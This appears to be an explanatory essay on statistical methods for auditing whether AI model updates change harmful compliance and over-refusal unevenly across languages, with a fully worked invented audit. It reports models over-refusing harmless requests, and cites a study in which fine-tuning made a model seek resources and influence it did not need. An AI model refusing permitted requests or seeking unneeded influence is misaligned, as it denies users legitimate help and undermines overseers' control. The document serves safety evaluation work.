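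Anthropic reports "minimal observed differences" between languages for Mythos Preview, which is fair, since the model's harmful compliance ranged only from 1.94% to 2.47%. But that describes the gaps within one model, not how they changed from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was safer in the other six languages than in English, and Mythos Preview lost most of that advantage. Harmful compliance rose by 1.8 percentage points in Arabic and 0.7 in English, and this 1.1-point difference can't be found by testing Mythos Preview alone.

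### Could chance explain the differences?

The cards omit error bars and prompt counts for single languages. They do give margins for all seven languages together, such as 2.16% ± 0.12 for Mythos Preview's harmful compliance. If this is a 95% margin from the usual formula, the number of answers behind it is

n = 0.0216 × 0.9784 × (1.96 / 0.0012)² ≈ 56,000

or about 8,000 per language. However, Anthropic put the handwritten set behind the Opus 4.6 results at only 6,000 prompts. If half of those were harmful, each language had about 3,000 different harmful prompts, and the remaining answers came from repeating them, for example with and without extended reasoning. Each rate therefore probably has the precision of between 3,000 and 8,000 independent prompts.

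That range matters a great deal. Comparing six languages with English on two outcomes in three replacements takes 36 interaction tests. With 8,000 independent prompts per rate, eight of them remain significant after Holm's correction:

- From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, harmful compliance fell more in Korean, Hindi and Chinese than in English, and over-refusal rose more in Hindi.
- From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, harmful compliance rose more in Arabic and Chinese, and over-refusal fell more in Arabic and Hindi.

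With 3,000 prompts per rate, only the larger safety improvement in Korean remains. The 1.1-point uneven effect in Arabic has a p-value of about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

A prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably be more precise, but only Anthropic has the individual answers.

### The test changed along with the models

Results for a language are hard to compare from one system card to the next because Anthropic keeps revising its test. The Opus 4.6 card added Hindi and a category on explosives. The Mythos Preview card added a category on illegal drugs, separated eating disorders from suicide and self-harm, and reorganised the prompts on child abuse. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with Opus 4.6, which flags some moderate violations that the old judge might have passed.

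The effect is visible in the results for Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has included in four cards:

| System card | Sonnet 4.6, harmful compliance | Sonnet 4.6, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (February) | 0.62% | 0.41% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 1.47% | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.82% | 0.40% |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | 2.29% | 0.40% |

Measured harmful compliance almost quadrupled for the same model, and the revisions affected languages unequally. Between February and April, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 0.61% to 2.00% in English and from 0.20% to 0.68% in Hindi. Someone who mistook this for a change in the model would report that harmful compliance had risen 0.9 percentage points more in English than in Hindi.

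Taking scores from different cards can hide a difference as easily as create one. If we take Opus 4.6's rates from its own card and Mythos Preview's from the April card, the uneven effect in Arabic shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.5. Anthropic warns that older models' scores may vary between cards, and it rightly retests those models each time, but this helps an outside auditor only if Anthropic publishes the retested scores separately for each language.

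For harmful and harmless requests, the Opus 4.8 results and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 combine all seven languages into one rate. The table shows the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, first for the bare model available to software developers and then for the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| | Bare model | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 2.29% → 3.35% | 1.71% → 0.80% |
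| Over-refusal | 0.40% → 0.59% | 0.99% → 1.54% |

The new model was less safe than its predecessor without the system prompt but safer with it. Neither comparison can be checked for uneven effects. The system prompt might work better in some languages than in others, as Garg and colleagues found for a note about safety testing. An audit by language would therefore need to test the models with and without it.

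A combined rate can also hide a problem in one language. The published margins imply an uncertainty of about ±0.2 points for the change in the bare model's harmful compliance. If the seven languages have equal weight, a rise of 1.4 points in Hindi alone would raise the combined rate by only 0.2 points, which is no more than that uncertainty. The measured rise of 1.06 points could be an equal rise in all seven languages, or a rise of 7.4 points in one and no change in the others.

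### How many prompts rare failures require

When a model fails on only 1% of prompts, an audit needs thousands of prompts to collect enough failures to compare. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts per rate is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of p(1 − p) / difference²

The sum has one term for each rate in the comparison. Distinguishing a rate of 1% in one language from 2% in another involves two rates, and the auditor needs about 2,300 prompts per language. Detecting an uneven effect involves four rates, one for each language before and after the change. If harmful compliance rises from 1% to 2% in one language and stays at 1% in the other, the auditor needs about 3,900 prompts for each rate.

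| One language | Other language | Prompts per rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 10% → 10% | 340 |
| 1% → 2% | 1% → 1% | 3,900 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 39,000 |

Detecting a doubling therefore takes about ten times as many prompts when the starting rate is ten times lower. Correcting for comparisons of six languages with English raises the requirement in the middle row from 3,900 prompts per rate to about 6,000 at the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure.

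Mythos Preview's over-refusal rate of 0.06% is lower still. To detect that an update had doubled it in one language but not in another, an auditor would need about 65,000 prompts for each rate measured. With 8,000 answers per language, the published rates of 0.03% in English and 0.08% in Korean correspond to about two refusals in English and six in Korean. These counts are too small to show whether Korean speakers fare worse.

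A test with no failures leaves uncertainty too. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 had responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. Since the usual standard error would be zero here, we can instead ask how high the true failure rate p could be before 300 successes in a row became unlikely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n prompts without a failure is 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. To make the same claim about seven languages separately, a developer needs that many prompts in each.

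### When is a difference minimal?

"Minimal" can mean that the measured gaps are small or that larger ones have been ruled out, and the second claim needs a confidence interval. For Mythos Preview's harmful compliance, the gap between any two languages has a margin of about ±0.4 points with 8,000 independent prompts and ±0.7 with 3,000. The largest measured gap, between Chinese and Hindi, is 0.5 points, so the true gap could exceed 1 point if the number of independent prompts is closer to 3,000. The margins for uneven effects are wider.

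The importance of a one-point gap depends on the outcome. If over-refusal doubled from 0.06% to 0.12%, users would get six more needless refusals per 10,000 sensitive but harmless requests, and few would notice. A small gap in harmful compliance can matter more, because someone looking for dangerous instructions can try several languages and use the one that works. The weakest language therefore matters more than the average, even for people who never use it.

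Anthropic has written enough prompts to measure such differences, but only in English. Alongside the Opus 4.6 results, it reported a harder test with 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of the harmful prompts and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%. Anthropic found this 0.1-point difference statistically significant because the test was so large, but a review of the answers showed no meaningful difference in safety. Dividing 70,000 harmful prompts among seven languages would give 10,000 per language, more than enough to detect a rise in harmful responses from 1% to 2% in one of them.

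By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had concluded that the harder sets provided little signal beyond the smaller ones, because models scored close to the maximum on both. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a test meant to rank models, but comparing languages when scores are near the maximum requires more prompts, or prompts on which the models fail more often.

Anthropic attributes almost all of Mythos Preview's higher harmful compliance to the new category on illegal drugs, where the model failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6. If the failure rate in this category rose from 5% to 25% in one language and from 5% to 15% in another, about 320 prompts for each of the four rates would be enough to detect the difference between the two increases. A table of this category by language could therefore reveal more than the published average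 over all topics, in which thousands of easy prompts dilute the failures.

### What a promise to test more languages would change

In February 2026, AI developers made a commitment in New Delhi on multilingual evaluation. More multilingual testing would help, but testing alone doesn't let outsiders detect an uneven effect. For example, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 in seven languages, yet readers can't tell from the combined rates whether the new model was worse for Hindi speakers.

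A small table could hold the missing information: both models' rates on the same prompts in each language, the number of distinct prompts, and the standard error of each change. Publishing it with the release is important because new models replace old ones quickly. Anthropic replaced its leading models several times between the February cards and November, when it announced its newest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An outside auditor who starts only when a new model appears may have little time to test the old one.

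## A complete audit, worked through with numbers

Published system cards contain too little for a full audit, so the one below is invented. A developer plans to update a chatbot so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, and wants to know whether the update will work equally well for twelve groups, made up of users of ten languages and two dialects of English. Before training starts, an auditor registers a plan to use 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts per group. The plan also sets 5 percentage points as the smallest rise in over-refusal that counts as harm.

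Both versions receive the same prompts. In each group, about a fifth of the harmless requests switch between refused and answered, so the standard error of the net change is √(0.2/500), or 2 percentage points. The net change can be small even when many individual results change. For Arabic it is zero because the new version refuses 50 requests that the old one answered, and answers 50 that the old one refused. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The share of individual results that changed was typically about five times the net change in score.

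| Group | Change in over-refusal (points) | p-value against zero | p-value against the average | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −2.3 |
| Spanish | −2 | 0.32 | 0.60 | −1.6 |
| French | −4 | 0.046 | 0.12 | −2.9 |
| Mandarin | −1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| Arabic | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.4 |
| Hindi | −3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −2.3 |
| Korean | −5 | 0.012 | 0.037 | −3.6 |
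| Thai | +7 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 | +4.2 |
| Swahili | +3 | 0.13 | 0.037 | +1.6 |
| Indian English | −2 | 0.32 | 0.60 | −1.6 |
| African American English | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | +0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −2.3 |

### From three flags to one

The changes for French, Korean and Thai are statistically significant when each language is tested separately against zero. It would be careless to conclude that the update helped French and Korean speakers, harmed Thai speakers and did nothing for the rest, because the English and French results differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

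The *heterogeneity test* checks for differences among all twelve groups at once. It adds up each group's squared distance from the average, measured in standard errors:

Q = sum of (change − average change)² / (standard error)²

The average change is −1 point. The squared distances add up to 124, and dividing by 2² gives Q = 31. As *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* explains, if all the true effects are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of groups. With 11 degrees of freedom, Q would average 11, and the probability of a value of 31 or more would be about 0.001. The update almost certainly didn't affect all the groups equally.

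Q is a weak test when only one group differs. If the update had raised over-refusal by 5 points in one language and changed nothing elsewhere, Q would have been significant in only about 29% of audits. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that a non-significant Q is not evidence of equal effects. An auditor should therefore test each group whether or not Q is significant.

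The formula also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Translations of the same 500 requests violate this assumption, because a request that happens to trigger the new version may do so in every language. These shared errors cancel when we subtract the average, so they make Q too small. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of groups, the corrected Q would be 31/0.8, or about 39.

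To find out which groups differ, the auditor compares each with the average. The standard error of this comparison is 1.9 points, slightly less than 2 because each group is part of the average. Thai is 8 points above the average, which gives a z of 4.2. Comparing Thai with the average of the other eleven groups gives the same z. Korean and Swahili are each 4 points from the average, in opposite directions, with p-values of 0.037. Under Holm's correction for twelve tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0042 and the next at most 0.0045, so only Thai's difference is significant. It would still be significant if the family also included the twelve tests for harmful compliance, which would lower the first limit to 0.0021.

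French and Korean are no longer flagged. The Korean improvement may well be real, but there is no good evidence that it was larger than the improvement elsewhere. Without Thai, Q falls to 13.5 on 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.19), so chance could explain the differences among the other eleven groups. That p-value is only descriptive, because the auditor removed Thai after seeing its result.

### How large is the Thai effect?

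The raw estimate of +7 for Thai is probably too high, because Thai stands out partly by chance. The variance of the twelve results is 11.3, of which measurement error accounts for 4. That leaves 7.3 for real differences, so the shrinkage weight is 7.3/11.3, or 0.645. This lowers the Thai estimate to about +4.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.3.

Medical reviewers use I² to measure the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. Here it is (31 − 11)/31, or 64.5%, which equals the shrinkage weight because all the standard errors are the same.

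The estimated spread can also indicate what to expect in languages the audit left out. Cochrane's formula for a *prediction interval* gives a range from −7.3 to +5.3 points for the true effect in another, similar group. So an average improvement of 1 point is weak evidence of improvement in an unaudited language such as Vietnamese. The interval relies on the effects being normally distributed, though, and Thai accounts for most of the spread.

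The Swahili estimate depends heavily on Thai too. If the auditor leaves Thai out as a special case, the weight for the remaining groups drops from 0.645 to 0.26, and the Swahili estimate falls from +1.6 to −0.5. The auditor can't tell from the data which estimate is right.

The auditor then writes 1,000 new harmless requests in Thai and another 1,000 spread across the other eleven groups, and registers a single test. Suppose over-refusal rises by 4.5 points in Thai and falls by 1.5 points elsewhere. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of 2, and the p-value is 0.003. In the first round, the same difference was 8.7 points.

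A smaller effect in the second round is normal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study from October 2026, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made a model more inclined to seek resources and influence it didn't need. The share of answers without this tendency fell by about 18 points on questions from a preliminary run and by 12 points on newly written ones. Combining the shrunken Thai estimate with the new result gives a rise of 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 6.4.

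This confirms that the new version has the problem, but it doesn't show whether the training recipe caused it. If the rise was an accident of one training run, repeating the run might remove it. Fixing a fault in the recipe would probably require different Thai training data. The drift study repeated three of its fine-tunes with new random seeds. The two runs gave drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points for one model, and 30.6 and 25.3 points for another. The second pair agrees within the margins of error, but its gap of about 5 points is larger than the whole Thai effect, so a developer would need several runs to trace that effect to the recipe.

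### Harmful compliance and the decision

The rise in Thai over-refusal could be a side effect of better protection, so the auditor looks at the harmful prompts next. Suppose harmful compliance fell from 10% to 4% in Thai and from 8% to 5% on average. If the update changed the outcome for a tenth of the Thai prompts, the standard error of the Thai fall is 1.4 points. Thai speakers clearly gained protection, but the extra 3-point fall relative to the average is not significant after correction. The update may have made the model more cautious in Thai on both harmful and harmless prompts. If harmful compliance in Thai hadn't fallen, Thai speakers would have had more over-refusal without any added protection, and the case against release would be much stronger.

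A p-value can't settle whether to release the update, because it takes no account of what each mistake would cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule from the *loss ratio* L, the cost of releasing a harmful model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. If q is the probability that the update is harmful, releasing it has an expected cost of q × L and delaying it has an expected cost of 1 − q. The developer should therefore delay when

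q > 1 / (1 + L)

The combined estimate for Thai gives a probability of about 27% that the true rise exceeds the 5-point limit. If the plan set L at 4, the threshold is 20%, so the developer should hold the update back. If it set L at 2, the threshold is 33%, so the developer should release it. Someone who chose L after seeing the Thai result could justify either decision, so the plan should set this ratio in advance.

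While the developer repairs the Thai problem, everyone keeps using the old version, which complies with 8% of harmful requests instead of 5%. This is a reason to choose a fairly low L when the suspected harm is a few more needless refusals. The rule is crude, since it treats a rise of 5.1 points as harm and a rise of 4.9 as none. If the limit were 2 points, the probability of harm in Thai would be 99%, and the developer should delay at either ratio.

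Dangerous answers justify a much higher ratio. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who initially thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The regulator should approve the model only after at least 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs at least 9,204. This audit's 500 harmful prompts per group are too few in either case.

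An auditor needs less evidence to justify a response that costs less. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a standard rule that a model's answer should be reviewed if the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. An auditor can use the same rule to decide when to collect more data. The shrunken estimate gives a 1.7% probability that over-refusal in Swahili rose by more than 5 points. The raw result alone gives 16%, and leaving Thai out of the pool gives a probability near zero. Holding the update back because of Swahili would be hard to justify, but testing new prompts would cost little and reduce the uncertainty.

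### Testing the audit on an unchanged model

All these calculations rely on standard errors that could be wrong. In a *null run*, the auditor collects two sets of answers from the same version of the model and analyses them as if they came from an old and a new version. The true difference is zero in every group, so every flag is a false positive.

The drift study did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. It counted how often the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets excluded zero, which should happen in about 2 of 40 cases.

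| Type of question | Intervals that excluded zero |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | 2 of 40 |
| Acceptance of human oversight | 1 of 40 |
| Harmful requests | 0 of 40 |

The total is 3 flags in 120 tests, against an expected 6, a difference that chance could explain. If the tests were independent, the true false-positive rate would lie between about 0.5% and 7%. One null run of the invented audit would be much less informative because it has only 24 tests. Even with a true rate of 5%, it would produce no flags 29% of the time, so the auditor should repeat the null run several times.

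A null run should copy the conditions of the real comparison, including the servers and sampling settings. When the researchers measured the same unmodified model on a later server, its score on self-interest was 2.8 points lower, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6. An auditor who ran the old version on one server and the new one on another could mistake such a shift for an effect of the update. If the auditor turns off the randomness in the model's answers, the two sets of answers will be nearly identical and the auditor will learn almost nothing from the null run.

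A null run also can't detect errors that arise only when the model changes, such as a new style of answer that misleads the automated judge. It doesn't help either if the judge changes between the two measurements. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. One judge became more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score after its update, although it still wrote a different justification for each. Zhang and Yang suggest checking about 200 judgements before switching to a new version. For an audit, it is simpler to score all the answers, old and new, with one version of the judge.

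### Showing that a group was not harmed

To claim that the update left the other eleven groups unharmed, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which tries to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. For Arabic, the estimate is 0, the standard error is 2 and the margin is 5 points. The first test checks whether the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more:

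z = (0 − 5) / 2 = −2.5

The first test gives a p-value of 0.006, which rules out a rise of 5 points or more. The second test rules out a fall of 5 points or more in the same way. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −3.3 to +3.3 points, lies entirely within the 5-point margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests is run at the 5% level.) So the auditor can say that the update changed over-refusal in Arabic by less than 5 points in either direction.

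To rule out harm, only the first test is needed, and statisticians call it a *non-inferiority test*. A group passes if its change plus 1.645 standard errors, here 3.3 points, is below the margin. The result depends on the margin:

| Margin (points) | Groups that pass | Groups that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | Mandarin, Arabic, Thai, Swahili, African American English |
| 5 | 10 | Thai, Swahili |
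| 10 | 11 | Thai |

Researchers have used all three margins. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used 2 points, as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used 10. Four of its models differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. Many other researchers set no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

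A margin of 5 percentage points is rather wide for over-refusal and far too wide for harmful compliance. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, that rate could nearly double and the model would still pass.

With the 5-point margin, the verdict for Swahili is "undecided", because its result is compatible with no change and with a rise of up to 6.3 points. If the true rise is 1.6 points, about 1,100 new prompts would give an 80% chance of clearing Swahili. The first round showed a rise for Thai, but did not show that the rise exceeds 5 points (z = 1). Isager and Fitzgerald extend the equivalence test to cover this case by also testing whether an effect lies beyond the margin.

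### Releasing an update because nobody detected harm

Many developers would release an update if no group showed a statistically significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated this rule for 32 groups with 512 examples each, where the update harmed one group by slightly more than the tolerance. The rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required every group to pass a non-inferiority test. The harm was especially hard to detect because it was so close to the tolerance. But the first rule also gets worse as the number of groups grows, since correcting for more tests makes each harm harder to prove.

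The second rule needs no correction for the number of groups. The developer can release a harmful update only if the harmed group passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other groups there are.

Good updates often fail this audit, however. If the invented update had changed nothing, each group would have an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of all twelve passing would be only 7%, assuming independent errors. Raising the chance that all twelve pass to 80% takes about 1,100 prompts per group. Singh's formula for planning an equivalence test gives 495 prompts, close to the 500 used here, but that provides 80% power for only one group and one direction. Ruling out changes in both directions for one group with the same power takes about 690.

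A pass also applies only to the settings tested. In the drift study, one model was fine-tuned on data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was within 3 points of a version trained on correct advice, inside a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points worse. If users or business customers can turn off a model's reasoning, the audit has to cover both settings.

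### The procedure in order

1. Register the groups, prompts, judge, family of tests, margins and loss ratio before training starts.
2. Run the old version twice on the same prompts and check how many false positives the analysis produces.
3. Run both versions on the same prompts, servers and settings, with reasoning on and off.
4. Have people label a random sample of answers from each group and each version, and correct the judge's rates.
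5. Calculate Q, then compare each group with the average, using Holm's correction.
6. Shrink the estimates and publish them next to the raw ones.
7. Retest flagged groups on new prompts, and retrain the model several times if the claim concerns the recipe.
8. Test every group for non-inferiority on both outcomes, and list it as cleared, harmed or undecided.
9. Apply the loss ratio. If the update fails, keep the old version and test the repaired one on new prompts.

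The new prompts in the last step are essential. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a developer who tests 100 harmful candidates on the same data and releases any that passes. The developer released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0% with it.

A series of updates can also do harm that no single audit detects. If four updates each raise over-refusal in Swahili by 3 points, each may fall within a 5-point margin and pass, but together they raise it by 12 points. Comparing every new version with one fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this.

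### Without the old model

An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model and may not have access to the old version. An auditor with only the finished model can run the same tests on the rates themselves and report static gaps. For open-weight models, a version without the refusal behaviour can serve as an approximate control.

Developers could help without releasing the old model by publishing a table of each prompt's score under both versions. Chandrahas's free software, evalci, can run paired tests on such a table, apply Holm's correction and compute clustered standard errors. If developers publish only overall rates, the auditor loses the precision that pairing gives.

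An auditor's best option is to run a fixed set of prompts on the current model before the next update, save the answers, and repeat the test when the model changes. The drift study cites a project by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes the developer made in the meantime, but it shows what changed for users.

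The auditor should save the full answers, not just their scores, so that the same judge can score both versions. For the twelve groups in this audit, that means saving 12,000 answers, or 24,000 with a second set for the null run.
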